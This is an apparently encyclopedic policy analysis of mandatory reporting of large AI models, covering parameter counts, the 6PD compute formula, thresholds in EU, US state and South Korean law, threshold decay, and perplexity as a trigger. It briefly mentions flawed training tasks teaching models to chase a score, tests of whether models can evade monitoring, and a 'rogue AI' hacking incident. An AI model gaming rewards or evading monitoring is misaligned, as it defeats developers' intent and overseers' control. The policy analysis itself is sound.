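# Mandatory reporting of large AI models and their parameter counts: design, verification and evasion

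## What is reported, and which laws require it

Mandatory reporting rules require a company that trains a very large AI model to disclose certain facts about it to a government, the public or both. These may include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the risks the company tested for and any serious accidents since. The first such rule to use computing power as the trigger was a US executive order of October 2023, which lasted less than fifteen months. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have since passed laws requiring some form of reporting. Several bills are before Congress, but none has passed.

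Most of these texts pick out the largest models by counting arithmetic, so the counting has to come first.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text it receives. The parameters start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions a little each time. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Models small enough for a phone have a few billion parameters at most, and the largest have a trillion or more.

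Models process and generate text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so a trillion tokens of training text is roughly 750 billion words.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single multiplication or addition on numbers with a fractional part. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which causes some confusion. The reporting laws use the total number of operations in training, regardless of the chips' speed. The US state laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations", so arithmetic on whole numbers counts too.

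Size and data combine into training compute by a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

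Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text requires about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The US state laws begin to apply above 10^26 FLOP, more than 800,000 times as much. A model with a trillion parameters would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The formula is approximate. It describes the first long training run and fits later stages, such as reinforcement learning, less well. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, P must be the number used per token. The formula still shows that size and compute are different quantities, since a model with half the parameters trained on twice the data takes the same compute. If a developer reports parameters, data and compute, a regulator can also use the formula to check whether the three figures are roughly consistent.

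### Why outsiders want the figures

Regulators care about training compute mainly because it gives an early forecast of a model's capabilities. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer has to budget for compute before a run begins, so the planned figure exists well before anyone can test the finished model for dangerous abilities. The forecast is imprecise because better data and methods let newer models match older ones with much less compute. The parameter count largely determines how much memory a model takes up and how many chips are needed to run it, and therefore who could use a stolen copy. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes.

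Lawmakers also have a more general reason to require reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in policies that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait, and much of the expertise needed to tell which is happening sits inside the companies. Drawing on California's law, the report recommends letting developers design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to verify it.

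Some supporters of disclosure want it for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of one of the federal bills, wants people to be able to judge whether to trust a model for a given purpose, and cites biased loan and housing rejections as an example of what can go wrong, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Katie Britt, four senators compare model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, to nutrition labels, and argue that outside evaluators need the information to assess a model's risks. The facts required depend on the purpose. A regulator deciding which training runs to watch needs facts such as FLOP counts, which would be of little use on a chatbot's label, and has little use for the list of supported languages that such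 a label might include.

The developers of the leading closed models (models that customers can use but not download) mostly withhold their parameter counts. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 it disclosed neither the size nor the training compute, citing competition and safety. Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading Claude and Gemini models either. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, so the public knows least about the sizes of the leading closed models, which are the ones regulators care about most.

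The New York State Legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. It concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardized.

### The laws and where they stand

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. All three state laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

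The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep documentation, including the model's parameter count, for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, though some open-source models are exempt. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. The EU's 2026 delay to its AI rules concerns high-risk systems, which are covered by a separate part of the Act.

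California next adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025 (IAPP, *The new frontier*, 2026). The act took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it also includes incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the Senate's bill, S.8828, whereas the definitions and findings given above come from the Assembly's bill for the same amendment, A.9449. Paired bills in New York's legislature normally have identical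 text, but the signed act is the authoritative source for the exact wording.

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires annual independent audits.

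All three laws cover "frontier models", meaning foundation models (the US term for models with broad training data and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and put the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. That seems right for anything a developer publishes, since a document posted to comply with California's law can also be read in Texas. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills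 in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus.

Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed, the reporter Rebecca Kern said in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This partly explains why the laws are similar. The companies' involvement doesn't necessarily make the laws weak, and Illinois has an audit duty that the other two lack, but it is a reason to check what the shared template omits. The transparency report required by the New York text covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report does not have to include the parameter count or training compute.

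### The federal bills, South Korea and China

One of the 2026 federal bills would fill half of that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8094, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, write disclosure rules for foundation models. Its sponsors unveiled it on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The rules would have to cover the computational power used to train and operate a model. The bill mentions parameters only in its definitions, which describe a foundation model as "generally" having at least a billion of them. Fully open-source models are exempt.

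Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford introduced the newer AI Systems Transparency Act on 24 September 2026, and the FTC would enforce it too (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The bill addresses consumer concerns. The summary in WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* mentions the data that models collect, safeguards for children and adults, and measures against misuse, for both open-source and closed models, but not model size or compute.

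A third bill is closer to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding new duties in the same areas. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, but its full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

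None of these bills has become law, and any not passed before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The White House has meanwhile issued an executive order that sets a voluntary standard for frontier AI safety, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). That standard does not require anyone to report anything, and for now the binding American rules are those of the states.

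South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, similarly requires developers of systems above a set amount of training compute to manage the risks and submit the results to the science ministry. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, whatever the size of the model.

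### Three problems

Existing laws and bills differ in what they require to be reported. The EU requires the parameter count, H.R. 8094 would require computing power, and the state laws use computing power to determine who must report but don't require it in the published report. Each choice favours one of the purposes described above over the others.

Someone then has to check what developers report. A developer calculates its training compute from its own records, and under the state laws it also uses that total to decide whether the law covers its model. If it calculates 9 × 10^25 operations, it does not have to report that model, and the total stays inside the company, where outsiders would not see an error or a lie.

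A reporting duty that starts at a numerical threshold also gives developers a reason to stay below it. Some ways of doing so are harmless, such as training a smaller model. Others depend on how the rule defines its terms. If the law doesn't precisely define "one model" or "one training run", a developer near the threshold has some say over what to count together, and a reason to choose the interpretation that gives a smaller total.

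## Which quantity should trigger the duty to report

A reporting threshold is a simple decision rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as comparing some quantity with a fixed value and giving more regulatory attention to whoever exceeds it. Under US banking law, for example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Such rules are crude because the duty starts all at once, while risk rises gradually. Lawmakers also have to choose something they can measure, even where the danger itself is hard to measure.

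Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. Its main advice on thresholds is to start from the purpose of the rule. Headcount or revenue may be enough for a rule meant to spare start-ups, while test results are better suited to one meant to catch dangerous abilities. The remaining choice depends mainly on how early a developer can know the figure, how far experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

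### The thresholds now in force

Most of the rules in force use training compute, at values a thousandfold apart.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's guidelines interpret it | 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates text, speech, images or video | The model normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must document it |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents |
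| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 operations | The model is a frontier model |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The developer takes on the heavier duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, through its enforcement decree | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must manage risks and submit the results to the science ministry |

The lowest figure, 10^23 FLOP, began as a parameter count. A recital of the AI Act treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data. The Commission converted this into compute. Training a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10^23 FLOP.

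EU lawmakers settled on a threshold of 10^25 training operations in December 2023, when outside estimates put only a handful of models, including GPT-4, above it. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it exceptionally does not. President Biden's executive order of the same year set its threshold at 10^26, above every model then publicly known. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such a model could be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a chatbot.

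H.R. 8094, the House transparency bill, uses its billion-parameter figure only as a soft floor to exclude small models. Above that floor, the bill has four alternative triggers, so a developer that falls short on one measure can still be covered under another.

### Why a parameter count alone misfires

Two examples in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models show how a parameter threshold and a compute threshold can cover different models. One model has 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which puts it under the 10^23 threshold. Another has only 0.6 billion parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts it over. A rule that started at one billion parameters would cover the first model and miss the second.

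The difference comes from the amount of training data. The smaller model has about a sixth of the parameters but was trained on about eleven times as much text. Dividing each compute figure by six times the parameter count gives about 3.3 trillion tokens for the larger model and about 36 trillion for the smaller one.

Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a small one for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. They pay for training once, but a larger model costs more to run every time someone uses it. A parameter threshold gives them another reason to keep the model small, because models below the threshold don't have to be reported.

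The parameter count has two advantages as a trigger. A developer fixes it before training starts, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can verify it exactly. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token have two counts, total and active, so a rule has to specify which one it means. These advantages are good reasons to include the count in a report, but they don't make it a good way to decide who has to report.

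### Revenue, users and tested capability

You can learn almost nothing about a model from its developer's revenue, but revenue does indicate whether the company can afford lawyers, auditors and a compliance team. That is the sensible reason for the $500 million threshold in the state laws. California's SB 53 counts the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so a developer knows each January whether it is above the threshold.

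A laboratory can raise billions from investors and sell nothing, so a revenue test can miss it. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic company-level thresholds because small organisations can build hugely influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by headcount in mid-2025. A test of company size would also cover a large retailer that was only trying out AI. The state laws avoid this by applying a revenue test only to developers that have passed 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million still has lighter duties, whatever its model can do.

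User numbers measure how far the effects of a bad model could spread. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the largest online platforms, and the AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users as one sign that a model has wide reach. But nobody knows the number of users until after release, which is too late for any duty that concerns training. A developer that lets people download its model may never know it.

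A user count also misses models that a company keeps for itself. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable deployed system in early December 2026 was one it used internally and had not released. The California Legislature's *SB 53* covers internal use to some extent. According to its digest, the largest developers must assess the catastrophic risks of that use and send summaries to the state in confidence, a duty that no threshold based on customers could trigger.

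Tested capability comes closest to what regulators care about. US product-safety law limits lead in toys to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory measures in a part that a child can reach. An AI rule could similarly cover any model that passes a set test, such as one for finding software vulnerabilities. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat such a test, which Bommasani and colleagues consider an advantage.

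Capability tests have serious weaknesses as a trigger. The results come only after the developer has trained the model, so they can't trigger a duty to give notice of a training run. The tests also become less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A statute that named a particular benchmark in 2024 would probably now name one that every leading model passes. Scores also depend on the tester's effort, tools and budget, and a developer that wants to stay outside the law has little reason to try hard.

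### The case for compute, and the case against

Training compute became the usual trigger because it does fairly well on all the practical questions. Bommasani and colleagues argue that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that the companies that run data centres may be able to check it. The AI Act makes use of early estimates by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training starts.

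The same report lists five weaknesses:

- Text, image and other kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, so one number can't suit them all.
- Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and the threshold needs frequent updating.
- Compute predicts risk poorly, because it leaves out how a developer distributes a model and how people use it.
- Developers are moving effort from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model works on a user's request.
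- Distillation and machine-generated training data make the accounting complicated.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone, and that it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

This seems right, and it implies that a threshold used as a filter should err on the low side. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer fills in a short form and the regulator takes no further action, whereas nobody applies the second test to a dangerous model that the filter misses. The state laws use 10^26 both to find the models worth examining and to impose duties on their developers, and a figure high enough to be fair for imposing duties may be too high for finding the models.

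Compute is also harder to check from outside than its supporters sometimes suggest. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York rule that let organisations decide for themselves whether they were in scope. Researchers found widespread "null compliance", meaning that when an organisation published no report, outsiders could not tell whether it was exempt or ignoring the law. The state AI laws also leave this decision to developers, who calculate their own compute.

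*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes the broader criticism that frontier AI laws largely assume capability gains come from larger pre-training runs. Caputo saw growing evidence in early 2025 that this approach might be reaching its limits, and that developers were getting gains from "reasoning" at inference time instead. OpenAI's base models improved sharply during 2026, so the forecast about pre-training now looks mistaken. The criticism of the laws is more convincing, because capability now comes from several sources and a threshold on total training compute captures only some of them.

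### How capable models slip under a fixed line

A training-compute threshold can miss advanced models even when no developer tries to evade it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high, so an outsider who relied on them would have assumed that the state laws covered models that fell below the threshold.

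Under SB 53's definitions, a frontier model's total operations include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, and a large frontier developer also exceeds the revenue threshold.

Suppose that Anthropic releases a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in all. It is not a frontier model, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report at release or report critical safety incidents involving the model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary of the law says the framework applies to "the developer's frontier models", so Anthropic could leave the new model out of it. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use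 have the same limit.

The law covers Anthropic as long as it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the line. The word "most" suggests that it has. As a frontier developer, Anthropic then has duties for that model but none for its more numerous models below the line. A rival that never crossed 10^26 would not be a frontier developer, even with revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic publishes system cards, its long reports on new models, whether or not a statute requires them. Where no statute does, it could stop, and a competitor would not have to publish any.

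This assumes that Kaplan's figure covers every stage of training, as the statute's does. If it leaves out reinforcement learning, some of these models might be frontier models after all.

*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. McCandlish added that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting a rule that would bind it more than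 its rivals, although only Anthropic can see the figures behind that comparison.

The gap had already drawn attention in California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI. It also reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, considered this a mistake.

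OpenAI's models show the same drift as Anthropic's. Each generation of GPT up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, attributes this to commercial pressure and does not cite reporting law as a cause. In its account, competitors were ahead in coding and OpenAI lacked the time and spare compute for another very large run, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

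#### How quickly a threshold decays

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If a certain level takes 10^26 FLOP now, then after t years it takes

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Within a year, a model with the same abilities, and presumably the same risks, as one the state laws would have covered at the start falls far below their threshold.

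By the same formula, lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains at sixfold a year. The rate is uncertain. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, from 2024, had the compute requirement halving about every eight months, or a little under threefold a year, and at that rate the cut would offset about 27 months of gains. Lowering the threshold once is worthwhile on either estimate, but it would soon have to be lowered again.

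Some companies may already be moving faster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a small AI developer, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of what OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3, and cost about half a million dollars. Magic then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and outperformed every publicly available open base model on tests of text prediction. The larger run works out to roughly 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a sixtieth of the states' threshold. These results show that a strong base model can now be trained with compute well below both thresholds, though they don't show that Magic has a frontier system, because a base model still needs post-training to become a useful product.

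A regulator could respond by cutting the threshold sixfold every year. After two years it would be 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and that much compute costs between $7 million and $9 million at Magic's prices. The law would then cover start-ups and university groups, which lawmakers have tried to exempt. If dangerous abilities do become that cheap to develop, exempting these developers is no longer obviously right. The usual compromise is to give small developers a light duty, such as a one-page notification, and require audits only from large ones.

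As companies spend more on computing, more models also cross any fixed threshold, including models that are unremarkable by the standards of the day. A threshold can therefore be too broad and too narrow at once, covering a large, inefficient model while missing a small, efficient one that is more capable. Raising or lowering the threshold fixes one of these errors but worsens the other, so dealing with both requires a second measure.

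### Pre-training loss as a substitute

One candidate for the second measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tracking it in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out the proposal, together with the company's internal measurements going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. His proposal is meant to slow development, whereas a duty to report is a milder requirement. A measure good enough to set those limits ought to be good enough to decide who must report, so perplexity is worth testing as a trigger.

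After pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers run it on text that it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Perplexity is e^L, and OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is L. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the recent model. The recent model was the one that began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what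 they will be.

Loss appeals to a regulator because it measures the outcome of pre-training rather than what went into it. If better algorithms let a developer reach a loss of 0.76 with a sixth of the compute, a threshold set at 0.76 would still catch the model. In the reactions collected by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, speaking personally, argued that loss may not be exactly the right measure but is much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress consists of gains in compute efficiency. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs, so the figure is available fairly early.

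Pachocki concedes four problems. Developers test on different datasets, so their results can't be compared. The measure doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pre-training, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so small improvements near that minimum may correspond to large gains in ability.

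Kaplan's reply concentrates on the third of these, with figures that are hard to get around. It compares loss with a score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a statistical scale that combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Faisal gives the values for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
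| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Anthropic's version of the index adds private benchmarks, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI*. Still, Epoch's scores for o1 and o3 are within about two points of Anthropic's. On either scale, then, there was about a year and a half of progress with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

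A reporting trigger at a loss of 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet having nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. According to Kaplan, loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model belongs in the reporting regime, but a high loss does little to rule one out.

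Thezvi reads OpenAI's curve in a similar way. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, is the exception. Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. A loss threshold would therefore have worked badly from 2023 to 2025 and might well work better now, but this variation makes it hard to write into a statute.

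SB 53 at least avoids this gap, because its compute total includes reinforcement learning. A rule based on loss alone would lose that coverage, and Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training could push laboratories towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, that could make models less safe, since flawed training tasks may teach them to chase a score instead of doing what the developer intended.

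Loss would also be awkward to administer. OpenAI's published figures come from tests on its own internal code, and Anthropic's come from different data in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. A new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can shift the result even within one company. A regulator would have to supply a common test set, keep it secret so that nobody could train on it, and specify how to adjust for tokenizers. None of this looks impossible, but counting operations is simpler.

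Kaplan would combine several measures: a capability index taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the laboratories would check them. Lorica also favours measuring AI's role in research, arguing that the share of model development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance figures. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers would know that figure while the work was going on, and it would cover internal systems that have no customers. But it has no agreed definition yet, and it isn't obvious how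 to divide a data centre's work between research that AI does and research that people do with AI.

On this evidence, the most defensible design for a reporting regime is a low compute threshold that triggers a brief notification, followed by capability tests that determine who takes on the heavier duties. The compute figure is available early enough to give notice of a training run, and the tests can find models like o3 that a single pre-training figure would miss. Both the threshold and the tests would need to be kept up to date.

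### Who can move the threshold

The EU has done the most to allow for changes to its thresholds. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. The 10^23 figure is even easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

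The Commission can also designate a single model as posing a systemic risk without changing the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists other criteria for doing so, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy of training, benchmark results and the number of users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that falls below the threshold. An efficient model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore still face the full set of duties if the Commission or the panel noticed it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this kind of flexibility, and argue that governments need a way to replace the metric as well as revise its value.

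South Korea's legislature left the threshold to an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without a new law. President Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to keep the order's technical conditions up to date, but that power ended when the order was revoked.

Similarly, a July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The enacted law instead requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature, which alone can make them. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, treats the question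 of which companies the law should cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

The department's review can propose a different metric as well as a different number, and it must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them. That requirement favours compute, or another quantity a company can forecast, over test results.

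A compute threshold decays quickly compared with the time it takes to change the law. California lawmakers return on 7 December 2026. If they receive a recommendation on 1 January 2027 and pass a bill that year, it would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train at the start of 2027 could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 by the time the law takes effect. A new threshold of 10^25 would still cover the equivalent model, but only for about another three months. New York and Illinois would also have to amend their laws for the three states to keep a shared definition of a frontier model.

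## How to count models and parameters

Every threshold applies to "a model", but it is not obvious what counts as one. DeepSeek released V4-Pro as a preview on 24 April 2026 and as a finished version on 13 August, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It released a smaller model, V4-Flash, alongside the preview, and both models can answer either directly or after reasoning. If a regulator asked DeepSeek to list its V4 models, it could honestly list one or half a dozen. The size of V4-Pro is also ambiguous, because DeepSeek gives two figures, 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion used for any one token.

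An order to "report your models and their parameter counts" is ambiguous until the law defines what a single model is and which parameters to count.

### The EU's lifecycle rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most developed official definition of a single model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before that don't start the lifecycle. If the provider or a contractor working for it later changes the model, before or after release, it still counts as the same model. The provider keeps one set of documentation per model and updates it, rather than writing a new set for each version.

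The 2025 guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) still cites the guidelines as current.

For high-risk AI systems, the same Act takes nearly the opposite approach. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification produces a "new" system, which needs a new conformity assessment. One test is whether the modification changes the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that this test doesn't carry over to general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose. They also conclude that there is no objective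 point at which an altered model becomes a different one. If that is right, lawmakers have to choose a convention and can judge it only by how convenient it is.

The guidelines specify when a model begins but don't define what it consists of. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) proposes that a model is trained parameters together with the architecture needed to run them, based on a review of 896 papers and more than 80 official and technical documents. Under this definition, prompts, settings and the documents that a chatbot looks up are not part of the model. Trained parts count as a single model if they work together to produce one output and could not do so separately.

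### Testing the rule

The lifecycle rule makes fine-tuned versions easy to count, but it may be too simple. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and an updated V3 that March. All three have 671 billion parameters and come from one pre-training run, so they count as one model in the EU. Yet *LLMs4All* (2025) rates V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and R1 as comparable to OpenAI's stronger o1. A single entry for all three would have to show when the abilities changed.

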